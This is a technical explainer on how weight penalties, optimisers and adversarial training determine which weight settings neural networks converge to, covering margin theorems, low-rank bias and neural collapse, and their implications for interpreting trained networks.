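# How regularisation and adversarial training change the solutions neural networks reach, and what this means for explaining them

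## Many networks fit the same data: the terms and the question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Training sets the weights by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on labelled examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Networks in practical use often have far more weights than training examples, and many different settings of the weights then fit the examples equally well. Regularisation adds something to training to favour some of these settings over others. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Both affect which setting training reaches, and therefore which one researchers in mechanistic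 interpretability have to explain when they use a trained network's internal parts to work out what it computes.

The choice matters because settings that agree on the training data can disagree everywhere else. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of a buyer who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Here a classifier is a region of the colour–softness square, and many different regions contain all the good mangoes the buyer has tried and none of the bad ones. Each of these regions has an empirical error of zero, meaning that it misclassifies nothing in the sample, but its true risk, the probability of misclassifying a new mango, can be almost anything. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, adds that most settings that do well on the training data generalise badly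 (they do poorly on new data), yet gradient methods tend to reach ones that generalise well.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard networks, trained with unchanged settings, still fitted the random labels perfectly. A network can therefore memorise labels that have nothing to do with the images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Because no solution could have generalised from random labels, the experiment did not show whether a network trained on the correct labels can also end up in a bad solution.

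Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed that it can in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, using two stages of training. They first made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label and trained a network until it fitted them. They then trained that network on the original images with the correct labels. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the correct labels from an ordinary random start. They ran this on four architectures and four image collections, five times each. In the plain version, both stages used only stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Other versions added one or more of three techniques to the second stage: data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), an L2 penalty on the squared size of the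 weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

The results below are test accuracies for ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random-label training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
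| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| L2 penalty and augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The first row shows that different solutions can fit the same training data. Two networks with the same architecture and the same perfect training score differ by almost 29 percentage points in accuracy on new images, and only their starting points were different. On other combinations of network and data, the drop in accuracy reached 40 points. The L2 penalty alone recovers most of the lost accuracy, but its results from the bad start varied more between runs, with a spread of 3.7 points against less than 1 for plain SGD.

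Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more to the success of large networks than researchers had understood. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because momentum alone closes almost all of the gap, and momentum is neither a penalty nor a change to the data. A later paper, *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), describes a similar bad start, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy, also for ResNet18 on CIFAR10. Ordinary SGD would stay there, since both the gradient and the batch noise vanish when the loss is zero on every example. Randomly perturbing the labels during training kept the weights moving and brought test accuracy to within 1% of the usual baseline, without weight decay or augmentation. A penalty is therefore one of several ways out of a bad solution. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an unusual learning-rate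 schedule might have let plain SGD escape, so they kept to standard schedules.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels can help or harm its later training on fresh images. It can help because the random-label stage aligns the weights with the main directions of variation in the images, which is useful whatever the labels are.

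Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved relative to the size of the final weights. Plain SGD moved ResNet18's weights by 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad start, which suggests that it changed the memorising network just enough to fit the correct labels. With all three aids, the weights moved by 12.4 from the bad start. Part of that increase may arise because the penalty shrinks the final weights, and the distance is divided by their size.

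### Terms for training

The *loss* measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels, averaged over the training examples. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a single score $N(x)$, a common choice for each example is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$. A score of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if the label is $+1$ and about 3.05 if it is $-1$.

A *solution*, or minimum, is a setting of the weights at which small changes cannot lower the training objective. At a *global minimum*, the objective has its lowest possible value. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes $N(x)=abx$, where $a$ is its first layer and $b$ is its second. If the only training example is $x=1$ with target 6, the squared loss is $(ab-6)^2$, and the settings $(2,3)$, $(1,6)$ and $(-2,-3)$ are all global minima. All three compute the same function, $6x$, whereas the two networks in the first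 row of the table compute different functions. In large networks, different settings that fit the same data can compute the same function or different ones.

A *penalty* is a term added to the loss that grows with some property of the weights. Adding $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss in the example singles out the solutions with equal layers. For a given positive product $ab=t$, the smallest possible value of $a^2+b^2$ is $2t$, reached at $a=b$. The whole objective then becomes $(t-6)^2+2\lambda t$, which is lowest at $t=6-\lambda$. This leaves one solution (and its mirror image with both signs reversed) out of an infinite set, but its product misses the target by $\lambda$. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain gradient descent this is equivalent to the squared penalty, but under other optimisers the two can differ.

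*Implicit bias* is the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others without a penalty. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, a special case of a result on balanced layers that Vardi reviews. Training from $(0.1,\,0.1)$ therefore ends at about $(2.45,\,2.45)$, and training from $(2,\,0)$ ends at about $(2.89,\,2.08)$. With the penalty, $a^2-b^2$ decays to zero as $e^{-4\lambda t}$, where $t$ is now training time, and both runs end at the same point. Roughly the same thing happened with ResNet18, whose end point depended on its starting point until something in the training removed that dependence.

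The *margin* is the smallest lead, over all training examples, of the correct answer's score over the best wrong one. If the correct label leads by 5 on one image, by 2 on another and by 0.2 on a third, the margin is 0.2. Liu and colleagues plotted the boundary learned by a toy network that separates two clouds of points in the plane. The boundary ran close to midway between the clouds when training started from random weights, but twisted past individual points with hardly any room to spare when the network had first been trained on random labels. Doubling both $a$ and $b$ multiplies every output, and therefore the margin, by four without changing any prediction. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$, and the *normalised margin* is the margin after scaling the weights to size 1. This scaling is necessary with the logistic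 loss because the loss never quite reaches zero, so once the network fits the data, its weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. Theorems about that direction usually prove only that it is a *KKT point* (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), which meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not attain it.

*Adversarial training* changes the data instead of adding a penalty. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as one optimisation inside another. For weights $\theta$, examples $(x_i,y_i)$, a loss $\ell$ and a radius $\epsilon$, the objective is

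$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(N_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner part searches for the small change $\delta_i$ to each input that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.03$, the attack may brighten or darken each pixel by up to 3% of the full range. For deep networks, the inner search is only approximate. The protection also covers only the chosen set of changes, and *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) warns that adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

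### Terms for the inside of a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of those activations. For example, a language model's activations might move along a particular direction whenever the text is in French. A *non-robust feature* predicts the label on clean data but stops predicting it after a small adversarial change to the input. A plausible example is a faint texture that tends to appear in photographs of cats.

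*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, which forces their directions to overlap. Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap causes *interference*, in which one feature falsely activates another. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. These false readings seldom add up if few features are active at once.

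A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches one feature. Given the activations from a French recipe, a good SAE might switch on one entry for French and another for cooking, and leave nearly all the others at zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of weights by the middle of 2024. But an SAE is itself a trained network, so its training can also reach different solutions. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained from different random starts can learn different features.

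A *circuit* is a part of the network's computational graph that reproduces a given behaviour. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, researchers isolated a circuit that identifies indirect objects, completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Faithfulness* is the share of the full network's behaviour on a task that a circuit recovers by itself. If the full network scores "Mary" 4 points higher than "John" and the circuit alone scores it 3.4 points higher, the circuit's faithfulness is 85%.

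### What the weights compute, and why training arrived at them

We can ask what a trained network's weights compute, or why training produced those weights. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied the first question. Biderman and colleagues observe that circuit analysis usually describes a finished model without explaining why the mechanism developed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes much the same assessment and proposes that a theory of training could show when common working assumptions hold, such as the assumption that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs.

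A network's weights and architecture determine every output, so in principle a researcher can work out what it computes without knowing how it was trained. The difficulty is finding the right description, because millions of weights can be described in a great many ways, and several descriptions may fit the behaviour the researcher has tested. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist, argues in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay for The Gradient, that it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis without attention to how a system developed. She compares this with biology, where some traits make sense only as leftovers from evolution. A network may likewise contain side effects of early training that someone analysing the final weights could mistake for crucial components.

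Knowing how a network was trained could narrow the search. If we can show that a training procedure only reaches weights with some property, such as a small total size, we can rule out any account of the network that requires weights without that property before inspecting them. In the two-weight example, infinitely many pairs compute $6x$, but an analyst who knows that training used a squared penalty can predict equal layers and check the prediction. Biderman and colleagues point out that an account based on training also applies to any model the procedure produces, rather than to one set of weights.

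How much this helps depends on how many networks the property rules out. Many networks with different internal structures may have equally small weights, and Vardi cautions that it is often hard to tell what the size of the weights implies about the function they compute. It is also unsettled whether interpreting a network ever requires knowing its training history. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the open problem of when the trained weights are enough for interpretation and when one also needs the learning dynamics. The stronger claim, that one can explain a model from its parameters given an account of how training selects them, needs several kinds of evidence.

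### What theorems, small models and large models can show

The main classification results in Vardi's survey exclude most networks in use, because they assume homogeneous networks trained with infinitely small steps for an unlimited time. ResNet18, for example, relies on skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it and generally break homogeneity. The assumption of unlimited time also matters. Even for a linear classifier, the distance to the predicted solution can shrink only as $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps, so halving the distance means squaring the number of steps. For regression with a single ReLU neuron (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs), no informative function of the weights describes which solution training tends towards.

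Showing that training selects a low-norm solution does not show that the solution will do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical theorems connect good generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of models. They argue that no comparable theorem connects it with the low norm of an individual model, and calling such a model "simple" does not supply one.

Small models allow exact measurement. A researcher can decide in advance which features the data contain, count how many the network represents, and retrain it hundreds of times with only the strength of the penalty changed. The two-cloud network of Liu and colleagues is small enough for a researcher to draw its whole decision boundary. However, researchers cannot tell from a small model alone whether the effect depends on the model's size or on the artificial data.

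Experiments on large models can show whether an effect persists at scale, but they are less precise. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with, and full training runs are too expensive to repeat often. Several things also tend to change at once, as with the three aids in the last row of the table. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit analysis covers one model and often a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. They report that in one of the few studies to go further, high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes.

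## What a penalty on the weights selects: the theorems

Scaling up all the weights of a homogeneous network doesn't change its predictions, so once the network fits the data, only the direction of the weight vector matters. Many directions fit the data, and a penalty can affect which one training reaches.

A linear classifier with two weights shows how. Suppose the training inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled $+1$, and the score is $w\cdot x$. Weights along $(1,1)$ or $(0.5,1)$ classify both inputs correctly. Scaled to length 1, $(1,1)$ has a margin of 0.71 and $(0.5,1)$ has a margin of 0.89, the largest possible. At that length, $(1,1)$ has the lower average logistic loss, 0.31 against 0.34, because its high score on one input makes up for its low score on the other. At length 10 the order reverses, with losses of 0.00042 for $(1,1)$ and 0.00013 for $(0.5,1)$. The loss falls exponentially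 with the score, so when the weights are long, the input with the lowest score accounts for nearly all of the loss.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in homogeneous networks of any depth or width. As the coefficient $\lambda$ of a squared penalty approaches zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of the penalised logistic loss approaches the largest that the architecture allows. In a homogeneous network, multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, so weights of length $\rho$ and normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ have a loss of roughly $e^{-\rho^L\bar\gamma}$. The penalty $\lambda\rho^2$ depends only on the length of the weights. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the minimiser's weights grow longer, and at great length the direction with the largest $\bar\gamma$ has the lowest loss. With a larger $\lambda$ the weights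 stay short, and a direction such as $(1,1)$ can have the lowest loss instead.

Wei and colleagues combine this with an existing bound on test error that depends on the normalised margin and the depth but not on the width. Since a wider network can always match the margin of a narrower one, the bound does not get worse as the network widens. Vardi cautions that it is still unclear how tight such bounds are, or whether they require a realistic amount of training data.

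### Training without a penalty

Gradient descent has a similar tendency without a penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if some weight vector separates the two classes, a linear classifier's weights grow without limit and their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its lead, so an example with a lead of 2 contributes about 20 times as much as one with a lead of 5. Doubling the weights turns these leads into 4 and 10, and the ratio rises to about 400. Late in training, almost everything added to the weights comes from the examples closest to the boundary.

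Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this to nonlinear networks. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that at some point in training the loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it approaches the true normalised margin. Any direction to which the weights converge is a KKT point of the largest-margin problem. Lyu and Li could not prove in general that the weights converge in direction, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) proved that the weights do converge in direction for the usual homogeneous networks.

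This takes a very long time. The weights of a network of order $L$ grow only as $(\log t)^{1/L}$. Lyu and Li trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for 10,000 passes through the data. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$. No ordinary training run goes that far, so the limit is best read as the direction in which training moves.

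The results with and without a penalty also differ in what they guarantee. With a penalty, Wei and colleagues identify the best solution, but their proof that training finds it covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, trained by gradient descent with added noise. Lyu and Li, who study training without a penalty, guarantee only that it leads to a KKT point.

### The weights as a sum over training examples

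The KKT conditions matter for explanation because they express the weights in terms of the training data. The largest-margin problem is to minimise $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ while keeping $y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge 1$ for every training example. At a KKT point there are coefficients $\alpha_i\ge 0$ such that

$$\theta=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x_i),\qquad \alpha_i=0\ \text{ whenever }\ y_iN_\theta(x_i)>1.$$

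The weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example that lies exactly on the margin. In the linear example the gradient is the input, so the weights are $(0.5,1)=0.25\,(2,0)+1\,(0,1)$. A third training input at $(3,3)$ would score 4.5, which is above 1, so its coefficient would be zero and the weights would not change.

In a two-layer ReLU network, $N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x)$, the condition can be written out neuron by neuron:

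$$u_j=v_j\sum_{i\,:\,u_j\cdot x_i>0}\alpha_i\,y_i\,x_i .$$

Each neuron's input weights are a weighted sum of the margin examples that switch it on. (An example that leaves the neuron exactly at its threshold may enter with a reduced coefficient.) An analyst could use this to connect a neuron's weights to particular inputs, but it doesn't give a way to calculate the weights, because they determine which examples switch the neuron on.

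A squared penalty gives a similar formula under weaker assumptions. Wherever the gradient of the logistic loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ is zero,

$$\theta=\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x_i),\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{y_iN_\theta(x_i)}} .$$

Here $s_i$ is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An example with a lead of 2 has a coefficient of 0.12, and one with a lead of 5 has 0.007, so the hardest examples again dominate, though every example has a nonzero coefficient. The derivation doesn't assume homogeneity or unlimited training time, so it also covers networks with skip connections. It does assume that training has reached a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, which noisy training achieves only approximately.

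#### A KKT point need not have the best margin

The formula holds at many points, some with poor margins. Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-0.1,\,1)$, both labelled $+1$, and the network has two ReLU neurons. In one solution, a single neuron with input weights $(0.82,\,0.90)$ and output weight 1.22 gives both inputs a score of about 1, and the other neuron's weights are zero. In another, one neuron responds only to the first input and the other only to the second. Both solutions satisfy the KKT conditions. The squared weights sum to 2.97 for the shared neuron and 3.99 for the separate ones, so the normalised margins are 0.34 and 0.25.

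Training can end at the worse solution. If each neuron starts with a positive output weight and is active on only one of the inputs, the other input contributes nothing to its gradient, and the neurons remain separate. A squared penalty does not prevent this, because it only shrinks each neuron's weights without changing their direction. An analyst who assumed that training reaches the largest margin would wrongly expect one shared feature instead of two.

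*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a KKT point is at least a local optimum if no neuron sits exactly at its threshold on any training example. Without that condition, it may not be even a local optimum. If the second input in the example moves to $(0,1)$, the neuron for the first input sits exactly at its threshold on the second. The two-neuron solution still satisfies the KKT conditions, but tilting one neuron slightly towards the other's input now lowers the total squared weight.

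### Why a squared penalty favours few distinct neurons

The shared neuron was cheaper for a general reason. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by $c>0$ and dividing its output weight by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, but alters the penalty. A neuron with output weight 4 and input weights of norm 1 costs $4^2+1^2=17$. With 2 and 2 it computes the same function for $2^2+2^2=8$. As in the two-weight network of the previous section, the cheapest split makes the two sizes equal, at a cost of twice their product:

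$$\min_{c>0}\ \Big(\frac{v_j^2}{c^2}+c^2\|u_j\|^2\Big)=2\,|v_j|\,\|u_j\| .$$

We call $|v_j|\,\|u_j\|$ the neuron's strength. At any minimum of the penalised loss, every neuron is balanced, with $|v_j| = \|u_j\|$, because otherwise rescaling it would lower the penalty without changing the network's output. The squared penalty on the weights therefore equals an unsquared penalty on the strengths, $2\lambda\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j\|$, at any such minimum.

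Removing the square changes which solutions have a low penalty. Suppose a network has two separate parts like that two-weight network, with targets 6 and 0.5, and $\lambda=1$. Each product ends up $\lambda$ below its target, or at zero if the target is less than $\lambda$, so the solutions are 5 and 0 and the weaker part disappears. A squared penalty applied directly to the two products would have given 3 and 0.25, shrinking both and removing neither. The unsquared penalty has the same slope all the way down to zero, so a product stays at zero if increasing it would lower the loss at a rate smaller than that slope.

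Merging neurons can reduce the penalty further. One neuron can replace two that have positive output weights and are active on the same inputs. Its input vector is the sum of theirs, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, with equality only when the vectors point the same way. Two neurons of strength 1, one along $(1,0)$ and the other along $(0,1)$, have a total penalty of 2 when separate but only 1.41 when merged. Two copies of the same neuron have the same total penalty as one neuron of twice the strength. The penalty therefore limits the number of distinct directions, but an analyst may still find the same feature repeated across many neurons.

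In a related result, Vardi reports that training biases two-layer networks with a single input towards functions with few linear pieces. The derivation of Fourier features in networks trained on modular addition also begins from a largest-margin problem.

Wei and colleagues built a data set on which learning a few good features provably reduces the number of training examples needed. Each input has $d$ coordinates, and all but two are coin flips unrelated to the label. For label $+1$, the first coordinate is 1 or $-1$ and the second is 0. For label $-1$, the roles are swapped. Four ReLU neurons, one for each direction along the two useful axes, are enough to classify every input. A network with at least four hidden units that globally minimises the penalised loss learns the task from a number of examples proportional to $d$. A kernel method that keeps the network's random initial features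 and learns only how to combine them needs a number proportional to $d^2$. It can fit the training set, but it does so by spreading weight over many random features that respond to the coin flips. The result does not show that an unpenalised network would fail, because a network that starts from small weights can move away from its initial features even without a penalty.

### Greater depth, lower rank

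With more layers, the squared penalty increasingly favours solutions that concentrate on a few directions. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices with no ReLU between them. The singular values of the product measure how strongly it stretches inputs along different directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The smallest penalty that produces a singular value $s$ with $L$ layers is $L\,s^{2/L}$, reached when each layer contributes $s^{1/L}$. Suppose two maps fit the data equally well, one with strength 2 in each of two directions and the other with strength 4 in a single direction. With two layers, both maps have a penalty of 8. With three layers, the penalty is about 9.5 for the first map and 7.6 for the second, so it favours the map of lower rank.

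| Layers | Cost of strength 2 in two directions | Cost of strength 4 in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 19.0 | 11.3 |

With one layer, the penalty is lower when the strength is spread across several singular values. With two layers, spreading it makes no difference, and with more layers the penalty is lower for the map of rank one. As depth increases further, the penalty depends less on the size of the singular values and approaches a count of the nonzero ones.

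Depth can also change the layers without changing the function. When training without a penalty drives the logistic loss of a fully connected linear network to zero, the product of all its weight matrices still converges to the largest-margin direction, as a single layer would. But *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* proves that every layer approaches a rank-one matrix aligned with the next, so that only one direction passes through the whole network. The function alone does not determine this structure. The connections between units also matter. In a network with diagonal weight matrices, gradient descent favours predictors that use few inputs, as Vardi explains, although stopping at a loss as low as $10^{-10}$ can remove that preference if the initial weights were large.

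Theorems also show that weight decay biases nonlinear networks towards low rank, mostly at the global minimum. But low rank is a poor guide to performance. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that training that encouraged high-rank weight matrices often gave better accuracy than training that encouraged low rank, and that low-rank networks were often less robust to attack than the baseline.

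#### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is an extreme form of this simplicity in classifiers. Researchers have observed it when training continues after the network has fitted the data. All training examples of a class come to have the same activations going into the final layer, the class averages of these activations spread out symmetrically (at right angles, for instance), and the final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average. A collapsed network would feed the final layer the same vector for every training photograph of a cat, whatever the breed or background.

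*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) proves that weight decay causes the first of these changes in networks that end with at least two linear layers. Training first reduces the error. Over a longer period, weight decay then balances neighbouring linear layers by making $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}-W_\ell W_\ell^\top$, the matrix version of $a^2-b^2$ in the two-weight network, shrink exponentially. When the last two layers are balanced, the activations between them can vary only in directions that change the final layer's output. That output must be the same for every example of a class, so the activations must be the same too.

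The other two changes require the final weight matrix to stretch all its directions about equally. Balanced linear layers make this easier because they divide the unevenness of their product equally. If the product stretches one direction 16 times as much as another, the final layer's ratio is 2 with four linear layers and about 1.4 with eight. Jacot and colleagues can bound the product's ratio only near a global minimum or at solutions that remain stable with large step sizes. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, the class averages came closer to being at right angles to each other as they added linear layers, as predicted.

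The proof for gradient descent covers few practical networks. It assumes that the first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR10) and that each later layer is no wider than the one before it. It also assumes squared loss, smooth activation functions rather than ReLU, and suitable initial weights.

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, tested the role of weight decay more directly, in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. In these networks, collapse means that a layer's activations vary in only as many directions as there are targets, that those directions match the targets, and that the weights align with the same directions. They trained ResNet-18 on images from a driving simulator to predict speed and steering angle, with decay values of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. Only the network trained with 0.005 collapsed.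 The others also reached low training and test loss, but much of their activity lay outside the two directions that mattered, and their weights were poorly aligned with the activations. A single training setting can therefore make networks that perform well on the same task quite different internally.

A simplified model shows why the penalty matters here. Let $H$ be the activations feeding the final layer, $W$ its weights and $Y$ the targets. Without a penalty, $H=W^{+}Y+(I-W^{+}W)Z$ fits the targets for any matrix $Z$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$. The term with $Z$ is activity that has no effect on the final layer's output. Removing it leaves the squared loss unchanged but lowers a penalty on $H$. An analyst who finds a feature in such a layer should therefore check whether anything downstream uses it.

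On artificial data, a larger decay of 0.001 also produced collapsed layers but raised both training and test loss. With moderate decay, the collapsed layers could have fewer dimensions than there were targets. When Rangamani and Unal trained a network to predict four nearly identical timings of the same matrix-multiplication program, the activations collapsed to one dimension instead of four. They conclude that weight decay is necessary for collapse, though they varied it on only three data sets. They acknowledge that it may not be sufficient, because for more than two classes a simplified deep model has solutions of even lower rank that do not show neural collapse.

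### Other penalties and other optimisers

These results depend on the penalty being squared. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron to minimise this penalty gives $2\sqrt{|v_j|\,\|u_j\|_1}$, where $\|u_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute input weights. Because of the square root, two identical neurons have a larger L1 penalty than one neuron of twice the strength, whereas the squared penalty is the same for both. The L1 penalty also depends on how a neuron's weights are spread across its inputs. Input weights of $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ have the same squared penalty, but their L1 sizes are 1 and 2. L1 thus favours neurons that each use a few inputs, which are easier to interpret if the individual inputs are meaningful.

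The optimiser matters too. Weight decay stops being equivalent to the squared penalty under optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, write the two resulting updates as

$$\text{penalty: }\ \theta\leftarrow(I-\eta\beta C^{-1})\theta-\eta C^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L,\qquad \text{decay: }\ \theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\beta)\theta-\eta C^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L,$$

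where $\eta$ is the step size, $C$ holds those estimates and $\beta$ sets the strength of the decay. With the penalty, Adam also divides the shrinkage, so weights with large gradients shrink less. With $\eta\beta=0.001$, a weight whose entry in $C$ is 10 loses 0.01% of its size per step, and one whose entry is 0.1 loses 1%. Decoupled decay, the version in the optimiser AdamW, takes 0.1% from both. In the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained, decoupled decay gave better test accuracy than the penalty wherever the two differed.

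AdamW does not minimise the total squared size of the weights either. When gradients are steady, Adam's division limits each weight's step to at most $\eta$. Training can settle only where this step cancels the decay, which requires every weight to be at most $1/\beta$ in size and any weight below that limit to have zero loss gradient. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that these are the first-order conditions for minimising the plain loss subject to a cap on the largest weight. With $\beta=0.4$ the cap is 2.5, which rules out the neuron with weights (4, 1) but allows (2, 2) and (2.5, 1.6), which compute the same function. AdamW therefore does not guarantee balanced neurons or anything that follows from balance. An analyst needs to know which optimiser applied the decay, as well as how strong it was.

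Batch size can affect how easily a network's weights can be interpreted. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) trained networks on functions that depended on only some of their inputs. Small-batch SGD shrank the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs to almost nothing. Gradient descent on the full data set reached a similar loss from the same start but left many of those weights in place, and later layers filtered out the irrelevant inputs. For linear networks, they prove that SGD has an extra shrinking effect proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The first-layer weights of a network trained with small batches may therefore show directly which inputs matter. Inputs that never vary, such as the blank corner pixels in MNIST, are an exception because the data provide no gradient for their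 weights, which go to zero only with weight decay.

### Is small size what makes weight decay work?

In many image networks, weight decay seems to work mainly by changing the speed of learning, rather than as the preference for small weights that the theorems describe. Batch normalisation rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread over each batch, so multiplying the layer's weights by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. A squared penalty on those weights therefore has no minimum to select, because shrinking them further always lowers it. Shrinking the weights does affect training, because their direction changes faster when they are smaller, at a rate proportional to $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$.

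Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network without decay. After every pass through the data, they rescaled each normalised layer to match the norm of the same layer in a network trained with decay. This reproduced almost all of decay's gain in test accuracy. Applying decay only to the last layer, the one layer without batch normalisation, made little difference. Decay therefore affected which solution training reached, but we cannot assume that in such a network it selected one with a small norm or a large margin.

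Goldblum and colleagues tested whether small weights are better than larger ones. They replaced weight decay with a penalty on the distance between the weights' squared norm and a target slightly above the value weight decay had produced. On CIFAR10, ResNet-18 reached 93.5% accuracy with no penalty, 94.1% with weight decay and 94.9% with the new penalty. The gap between the two penalties shrank to 0.2 points on normalised images, and was just as small in two networks without batch normalisation. They conclude that the benefits of weight decay are unlikely to come from small weights being better.

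That conclusion weakens the margin theorems less than it may seem to. If the alternative penalty holds a homogeneous network at a fixed norm, training can still lower the loss by changing the direction of the weights. Training stops where the loss gradient is parallel to the weights, and once the network fits the data, such a point is also a stationary point for ordinary weight decay with some coefficient. A larger target norm corresponds to a weaker penalty, and Wei and colleagues studied the weak-penalty limit. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a smaller norm is always better, but it leaves open whether a good direction explains the gain.

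Granziol (2020) argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that weight decay should make minima sharper under cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for any number of classes). This conflicts with another common account, that weight decay leads to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and that flat minima generalise well. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.10 when the lead on a training example is 2, but only 0.007 when the lead is 5. The penalty keeps the weights and the leads small, so the network stays where the loss is more curved.

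His measurements are consistent with this. For logistic regression on MNIST, raising the penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.0001 and then 0.0005 increased validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.0% and then 94.1%, while the largest curvature of the loss rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and then 15.8. In a 164-layer residual network, the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, from 73.1% to 77.4%, while an overall measure of curvature became about 60 times larger.

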